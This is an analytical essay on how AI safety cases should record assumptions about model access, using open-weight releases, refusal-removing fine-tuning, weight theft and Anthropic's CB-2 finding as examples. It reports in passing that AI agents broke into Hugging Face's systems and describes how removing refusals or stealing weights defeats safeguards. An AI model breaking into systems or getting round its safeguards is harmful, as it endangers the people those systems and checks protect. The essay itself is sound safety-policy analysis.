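Inkling has about eight times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and it accepts images and audio as well as text. Image input removes one limitation OpenAI had cited for gpt-oss, which can't process a photograph of a failed experiment.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests on weapons and hacking, on a broad range of other misuse, and on harmful prompts, which could include images or audio, in 17 languages. It reports results in line with those of other open models. Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI tested the claim about serious misuse, by examining whether the model could help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological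 and nuclear weapons.

Thinking Machines then fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The altered model gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company says the study was meant to elicit "worst-case capabilities", but describes only training the model not to refuse. OpenAI had gone further by training gpt-oss in the dangerous skills.

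This may not have mattered much. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and web browsing. But one study of a smaller, older model is weak evidence about what a specialist could add to Inkling.

Thinking Machines also didn't publish its scores for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card "much shorter" than he expected from American AI companies. Most of the safety scores in the card measure how the released version responds to harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can change that behavior.

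The conclusion is still plausible for hacking, because attackers had little reason to want Inkling when they could download GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at the time. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling scored 63.8%.

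The case is less clear in other areas. The general benchmarks don't measure how useful Inkling would be to someone in a biology laboratory. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports higher scores for Inkling than for MiMo V2.5, the only other open model it lists with audio scores, on all three audio tests. A model that takes audio and images might be easier for a novice to use while their hands are busy. Thinking Machines says it considered whether features like these made harmful abilities easier to use, but doesn't give the evidence.

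Fifteen days after Inkling, the company released Inkling-Small, which does slightly better on some benchmarks and can run in compressed form on a single high-end chip. The company reached the same conclusion about the new model's risk. Other open models of similar size and ability were already available, which supports that conclusion, but the short interval between the releases also shows how quickly hardware requirements can stop being a barrier.

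### No dangerous uplift, or none beyond what is already available

OpenAI made both an absolute and a relative claim about gpt-oss. The absolute claim is that the model gives people no dangerous uplift compared with having no AI help. The relative claim is that it gives them none compared with using the best existing open model. Thinking Machines made only the relative claim about Inkling.

| | Absolute claim | Relative claim |
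|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | A threshold for dangerous help | A fair comparison with existing open models |
| If existing open models are already dangerous | An equally capable model fails | An equally capable model passes |
| If someone releases a stronger open model | The claim is no easier to defend | The claim becomes easier to defend |

There is a good case for the relative claim. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, keeping another one private hardly slows them down and deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. The claim is also easier to test, because a developer doesn't have to decide how much help is too much, and if the tests are unrealistic, they are probably unrealistic for both models. OpenAI gave the relative comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier models because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after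 release.

OpenAI's comparison was also cautious. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models, which therefore looked weaker than an attacker could make them. The true difference was probably smaller than the one they measured. But they never found out how dangerous the existing models could become, so nobody can say whether matching them is safe.

Wallace and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that a series of open releases could take open models to High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements". This could happen because each model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a test has a margin of error of 4 points and each new open model scores 3 points more than the last, every developer could honestly report no detectable increase in risk, even though the best open model would score 30 points higher after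 ten releases.

The set of open models available for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI concluded from further tests that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. If OpenAI had finished its study a few weeks earlier, the same model might have counted as an advance. A relative claim therefore means little without a date and the names of the models compared.

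Developers can also use open models to help build later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. Comparing test scores does not measure what a release contributes to the next model.

A developer could correctly reply that withholding its own model would not undo earlier releases, but this only justifies matching the existing level of risk, not going slightly above it. To catch gradual increases, a developer could also compare its model with the best open model from a year earlier, or set an absolute limit regardless of what others have released. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.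 It plans to publish the conditions under which it would stop releasing weights, but until it does, its argument for Inkling has no clear stopping point.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers could make the absolute claim easier to defend by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. Thinking Machines hopes this will work in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents. If the model never trained on those documents, an attacker who removes its refusals still won't get the knowledge from it. The attacker would have to find the material and train the model on it.

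The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. But on biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving the data is a mild measure, so this result doesn't show that stricter filtering would fail.

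Filtering is less promising against hacking, because a model without the knowledge attackers use would be much less useful to defenders too. A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

### How long restricting one model helps

A developer that doesn't release its model's weights can keep its filters, identity checks and bans. But those measures apply only to its own model, and they lose most of their value once someone releases the weights of an equally capable one.

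Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the average lag at three months. Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on that index since January was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For cybersecurity, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The low end comes from short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The high end comes from simulated networks such as The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has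 fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

It isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew after July either. About half a year seems a reasonable working estimate of the cybersecurity lag.

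Half a year still makes a big difference when models are improving this quickly. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

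Suppose a developer launches a powerful hacking model in September and gives it only to vetted defenders. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model by some point between January and April. The developer may still be right that nobody outside the group can use its own model. But if it claims in its safety case that its restrictions keep this level of ability away from criminals, that claim will be false by the spring, however well the restrictions work.

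GLM-5.2, the open-weight equal of Opus 4.6, may also be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and estimates that GLM-5.2 would have cost $6.12 at its developer's advertised prices.

Restricting access is still worthwhile if defenders use the months it gives them. Thinking Machines proposes releasing powerful models in stages. Defenders would get access first to find and repair flaws, and some could fine-tune the model for defensive work. The public would then get monitored access, which would reveal patterns of misuse while the developer could still respond. The developer would release the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. A developer at the frontier would have to finish the early stages within a few months, because after that another company may have published an equally capable model without a staged release.

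People disagree about who benefits when a model's weights are released. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence developed against one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit, since hospitals can't change their methods within a week as ransomware gangs can. If he is right, a few months' warning will help software companies that can release a fix quickly more than the hospitals that have to install it.

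Governments face the same limit as developers. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet. A review could lead a company to hold back a closed model, but the framework wouldn't cover an open model of equal ability released a few months later.

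## How a safety case records its assumptions about access

After a developer restricts access to a hacking model, another company may publish an equally capable one within months. The developer's staff then have to notice, and have to know which claims in the safety case assumed that no such model existed. They can identify those claims only if the safety case lists its access assumptions where people will find them.

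### Scope and deployment assumptions

Buhl and colleagues make scope one of the four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system, including its safeguards and who can use it, and lists the assumptions under which the case holds. In their sample case, the developer allows for a year of better prompting and scaffolding, and for further training, measured against 10% of the computing used in pre-training (the main early stage of training). If improvements exceed these allowances, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

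Setting the limits in advance is sensible because a company with a popular product will be tempted to argue that nothing important has changed. But the 10% limit would miss most fine-tuning. The model in the sample has a trillion parameters and took 10²⁶ calculations to pre-train. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning this model on 125 million tokens, the amount that $1,000 once bought for GPT-3.5 Turbo, would take about 7.5 × 10²⁰ calculations. That is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the pre-training total, but probably enough to remove the model's refusals. A safety case therefore needs a separate rule that any new kind of access triggers a review.

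The sample also shows how reliable an access assumption may have to be. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance per year of stealing the weights, and a stolen copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing such an event. The risk from theft alone is then one in a million per year, ten times the limit.

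*Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, gives access assumptions a separate step. The developer first describes the system and its proposed deployment, such as giving 1,000 test users a chat window, and then lists the outcomes it must prevent. Next, it justifies its deployment assumptions, the parts of the argument that don't depend on the AI's behaviour, before analysing how the AI might cause those outcomes. Two of the paper's examples are that the weights are secure from human attackers and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service.

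The developer has to support these statements with evidence. To test the security of the weights, Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside auditors try to break it. The promise about terms of service is harder to test, because a customer who intends to break the terms will behave well until it has access. The best evidence would probably be how earlier customers behaved and what the versions of the model they trained could do.

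Assumptions about people are also harder to separate from claims about the model than this step suggests. Clymer and colleagues assume that outsiders will not steal the weights "without meaningful assistance from AI systems". That assumption doesn't cover theft with such assistance, which accounts for more of the risk as models get better at hacking, so the developer has to address it in the later steps.

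### Writing an assumption into the argument

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams. Clymer and colleagues recommend Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which rectangles contain the claims, called goals, and parallelograms contain the strategies for supporting them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

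GSN also has nodes for context and for assumptions. For the goal "Technical non-experts cannot use version 1 to attack a power company", a context node could contain "through the API, without fine-tuning, for twelve months", and an assumption node could contain "nobody outside the company has the weights". A developer who changes the context is making a different claim and needs a new argument, whereas if the assumption turns out to be false, the claim stays the same but loses part of its support.

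Goemans and colleagues write their cyber template in Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation that records assumptions as side-claims. Barrett and colleagues explain that a side-claim states what has to be true for one step of the argument to work. For example, a developer might argue that because non-experts get no useful help from version 1 through the API, they get no useful help from version 1 at all. This follows only if non-experts have no other way to use version 1 or a copy of it. Stating that condition as a side-claim makes the step valid and shows a reviewer exactly where to challenge it.

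A side-claim seems slightly better for recording an assumption about access, because it is attached to the step of the argument that depends on the assumption. A developer can attach an assumption node to a broad goal without working out which step that is. But a developer can fill in either one without any evidence.

### Looking for reasons an assumption might fail

Barrett and colleagues describe three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a copy of the supposedly secure weights for sale online. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the auditors having tested only one of the company's data centres. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, customers can use the API to copy the model's abilities into their own model even if the weights are secure, so secure weights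 don't establish that nobody else has those abilities.

To help developers find such problems, Barrett and colleagues wrote a checklist of 19 questions about an inability argument for cyberattacks. The questions cover faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in the argument, and biases such as overconfidence.

Key terms may change meaning within a safety case. For example, "uplift" may have a stricter meaning in the claims near the top than in the claims that support them. This would happen if a developer claimed at the top that the model doesn't speed attackers up, but supported that claim using the cyber template's definition of uplift, which doesn't count extra speed.

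A developer can make incompatible assumptions in separate safety cases. It might assume in a case about cyberattacks that its staff can read flagged conversations, but assume in a case for a product with zero data retention that they can't. Each case could look reasonable alone, but the developer can't rely on the first for customers who use that product. Similar conflicts are likely when a developer lifts its cyber filters for one group of partners and its biology filters for another.

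The checklist has no question specifically about access, and its examples mention open weights only once. A useful addition would be "At what access level did you collect this evidence, and are you offering the same level?"

A tick on a checklist shows only that somebody considered the question. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers will reason towards the conclusion they want, and recommend that challengers inside and outside the company look for flaws. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Somebody involved said this was partly because the reviewers were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

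### A register of five assumptions

Even with a good diagram, people may forget to recheck the assumptions in it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes two practices from safety engineering that can help. An organisation uses a hazard log to keep track of the dangers it has to deal with, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. A developer could combine these ideas in a register of its access assumptions. The register for the hypothetical assistant with safeguards might look like this.

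| Assumption | Evidence | Warning sign | Person responsible | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are secure | Outside experts tried to steal them and failed | An unexplained transfer of data, or a copy online | Head of security | Drop every claim that relies on safeguards for that version, and warn the authorities |
| Only vetted customers can fine-tune | Records of the checks, and tests of the versions customers trained | A customer's version stops refusing harmful requests | Head of customer vetting | Suspend the customer, and the service if others could do the same |
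| Logs are kept for 30 days | Staff reconstructed a staged attack from the logs | A new product or customer is exempt | Head of misuse investigations | Restore the logs, or limit exempt users to a weaker model |
| Identity checks are costly to defeat | Testers needed at least 15 hours to replace a banned account | Banned users return sooner, or verified accounts go on sale | Head of account security | Tighten the checks and recalculate the uplift |
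| No open model is equally capable | Monthly tests of the best open models, with fine-tuning | A new model scores within a margin set in advance | Head of capability testing | Stop claiming that restrictions keep this ability from criminals, and warn defenders |

The developer can restore its logs or tighten its identity checks within days, but it can't retrieve stolen weights or unpublish a competitor's model. For the assumptions about theft and competitors, it therefore has to put more effort into detecting problems early and planning its response.

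Each row should also list the labels of the claims that depend on it, and the person responsible for it needs the authority to act. A head of sales, for example, would be a bad choice to decide whether a large customer should lose access. Clymer and colleagues go further and want auditors to monitor whether a safety case still holds, and regulators to revoke approval if it doesn't.

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) already have to record some of their assumptions about access to their most capable models. They send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions on offer and how the developer expects people to use them. The report must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the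 developer has to update the report. The warning signs in the register would be a good start on that list.

### Opening fine-tuning to everyone

Suppose the developer now decides to let anyone with a payment card fine-tune the assistant. The developer knows in advance that the second row of the register will become false on launch day.

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, argue that companies should set a procedure in advance for decisions like this one. They propose a "Responsible Access Policy", under which a company tests what the model can do under each style of access, assesses the skills and resources of each group of users, and commits to conditions for granting or revoking access. The company records the results in a matrix of access styles and user groups. It also promises not to offer any new style of access without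 a safety case.

Under such a policy, the developer would have to fine-tune the assistant itself before the launch, consider who might sign up, and announce what would make it close the service. If the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a long trial period in a closely monitored API. Their proposal appears in a short workshop paper, without evidence that it improves decisions. They acknowledge that taking access away can hurt people who have come to depend on it, which gives the developer a reason not to follow its own rule.

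If the developer skips all this and simply opens the service, some of its claims stand and others lose their support.

| Claim | After the change | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The standard version did not finish a simulated attack unaided with 100 million tokens | Stands | It describes a test of a version that hasn't changed |
| A copy that the developer retrained for hacking did not finish either | Stands | It describes a test of that copy |
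| No version that customers can use would finish unaided | Unsupported | Nobody has tested the versions that customers will train |
| Novices cannot carry out an attack with the assistant | Unsupported | They can use versions that nobody in the trial had |
| The safeguards triple the time an attacker needs | Unsupported | The red team tested the standard version |
| Nobody outside the company has the weights | Stands | Customers' versions stay on the developer's servers |
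| Deploying the assistant does not pose unacceptable risk | Unsupported | It depends on the unsupported claims |

In the method that Barrett and colleagues use, a claim becomes unsupported, along with every claim above it, if a defeater removes the reason for believing it. The claim becomes false only if a defeater proves it wrong. Novices might still be unable to carry out an attack after the launch, but the developer no longer has grounds to say so.

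The only model-alone claims that still hold are narrow ones about versions the developer has tested. If the retrained copy failed by a wide margin, despite better training than customers could manage, the developer could use that result to re-establish the claim about customers' versions. The developer would still need to show that a person working with such a version couldn't supply what the model lacks.

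A new test may not be enough to support the claim about tripled time. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the safeguarded assistant added 0.1 successful attacks a year, the unsafeguarded one added 0.5, and the limit was 0.15. If fine-tuning removes the safeguards completely, the assistant exceeds the limit when more than one in eight attackers uses fine-tuning. Filters that also screen the fine-tuned versions would make this less likely, but the developer would have to test the filters on those versions.

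Other assumptions in the register could fail too. If the new customers don't go through identity checks, a banned user can return with another card. If some of these customers can fine-tune a model and use it without retained logs, the developer may not notice what they have built.

### The CB-2 finding for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged to disqualify Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. In its view, these weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human experts.

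The CB-2 finding is about the model, so it doesn't rely on any of the five rows in the register. If somebody stole the weights, Opus 5.5 would still have the weaknesses Anthropic found, at least until the thief trained it further.

Under the CB-1 finding, by contrast, Anthropic accepts that the model may help people make known weapons, so its case for releasing Opus 5.5 has to rely on safeguards, and therefore on most of the register. In the executive summary, Anthropic follows the finding with one sentence about deployment, which says that Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But Fable 5's safeguards have changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. "The same safeguards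 as Fable 5" would have meant something quite different in July, so a register entry would need a version number or a date.

Access to this level of ability has also become wider and cheaper. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to trusted partners, while Opus 5.5 is on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that earlier model, thezvi accepts that a model similar to Mythos should get the same verdict, provided that being faster and half the price doesn't change the answer. This seems right, because a lower price can't give a model a skill it lacks, but it does let a team afford more attempts.

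One question in the same commentary is why Fable needs strict biology classifiers if Opus 5 doesn't, given that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. Anthropic has removed this inconsistency for Opus 5.5 by applying the Fable safeguards. But outsiders could judge such decisions more easily if Anthropic stated which test results require which safeguards.

Some safeguards don't cover every user. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes "preserved thinking", which stops API users from editing the model's earlier context and makes it harder to copy the model's capabilities through large numbers of requests. It applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so a safety case that relied on it would also have to address every older account. Organisations can apply to a verification programme if the safeguards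 obstruct their biological research. A claim about "users of Opus 5.5" should specify whether it includes these organisations.

The meaning of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies, covers a revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. The threshold used to focus on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But assisting a team sounds easier than replacing world-leading specialists, so a model might cross the threshold as first worded but not as worded now. The checklist has a similar problem with "uplift", though there the meaning changes between levels of one argument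 rather than over time. Any comparison of the CB-2 findings for two models needs to account for which wording applied to each.

Anthropic sets out some of its risk arguments in a form close to a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims and lists reasons the argument could be wrong, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes. Weight security appears in an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use. A reader who wants to know what the release of Opus 5.5 assumes about access has to combine the system card, this report and the announcements about individual products. A register would put these assumptions in one place, and Anthropic could keep sensitive details out of the public version.

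### The objection from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by three researchers at the University of York, criticizes developers for writing safety cases only after building the model. The same criticism applies to the register. The researchers point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because the test flights didn't end in a crash. Engineers call a safety case that only confirms an earlier decision "paper safety."

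In established practice, engineers first identify hazards, then eliminate the ones they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also notes that they usually list hazards before building the argument, and often divide the argument by hazard.

For access, this would mean asking early in development what happens if somebody retrains or steals the model. A developer that asked before training could leave dangerous biology papers out of the data. If it waits until it is about to publish the weights, it can only test the model, add safeguards that users can remove, or cancel the release. The register would therefore be more useful if the developer started it before training.

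The York researchers also object that Goemans and colleagues support the claim about novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for recommending that a third party write a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, because the British Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected that idea.

The papers they criticise partly answer the complaint. Barrett and colleagues had already argued for the claim about novel attacks, though they don't consider the argument strong. Clymer and colleagues have developers list unacceptable outcomes near the start, which is close to listing hazards, and want auditors to keep checking the case after release. Buhl and colleagues mention that developers in some industries write the case before building the system and keep updating it. These answers are incomplete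 because most of the detailed work on AI safety cases still concerns the decision to deploy.

A general-purpose model isn't much like an aircraft, because its developer may not know what it can do until after training and can't list every use in advance. The York researchers accept that some of their field's quantitative methods will probably struggle with systems this uncertain. This uncertainty means that a list of hazards is likely to be incomplete, but it doesn't justify putting off writing one, because developers already know that people steal weights, remove refusals and share accounts.

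Developers also revise some of their conclusions after release. In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Safety engineers ask for this kind of updating, although this example concerns the models' behaviour rather than people's access to them.

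One principle from British safety regulation would make access decisions stricter. Companies have to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer that opened fine-tuning to everyone might calculate that the risk was still below its limit. Under this principle, it would also have to explain why it had dropped its customer checks. Keeping them would have lost it some sales but might have excluded most of the people it was worried about.
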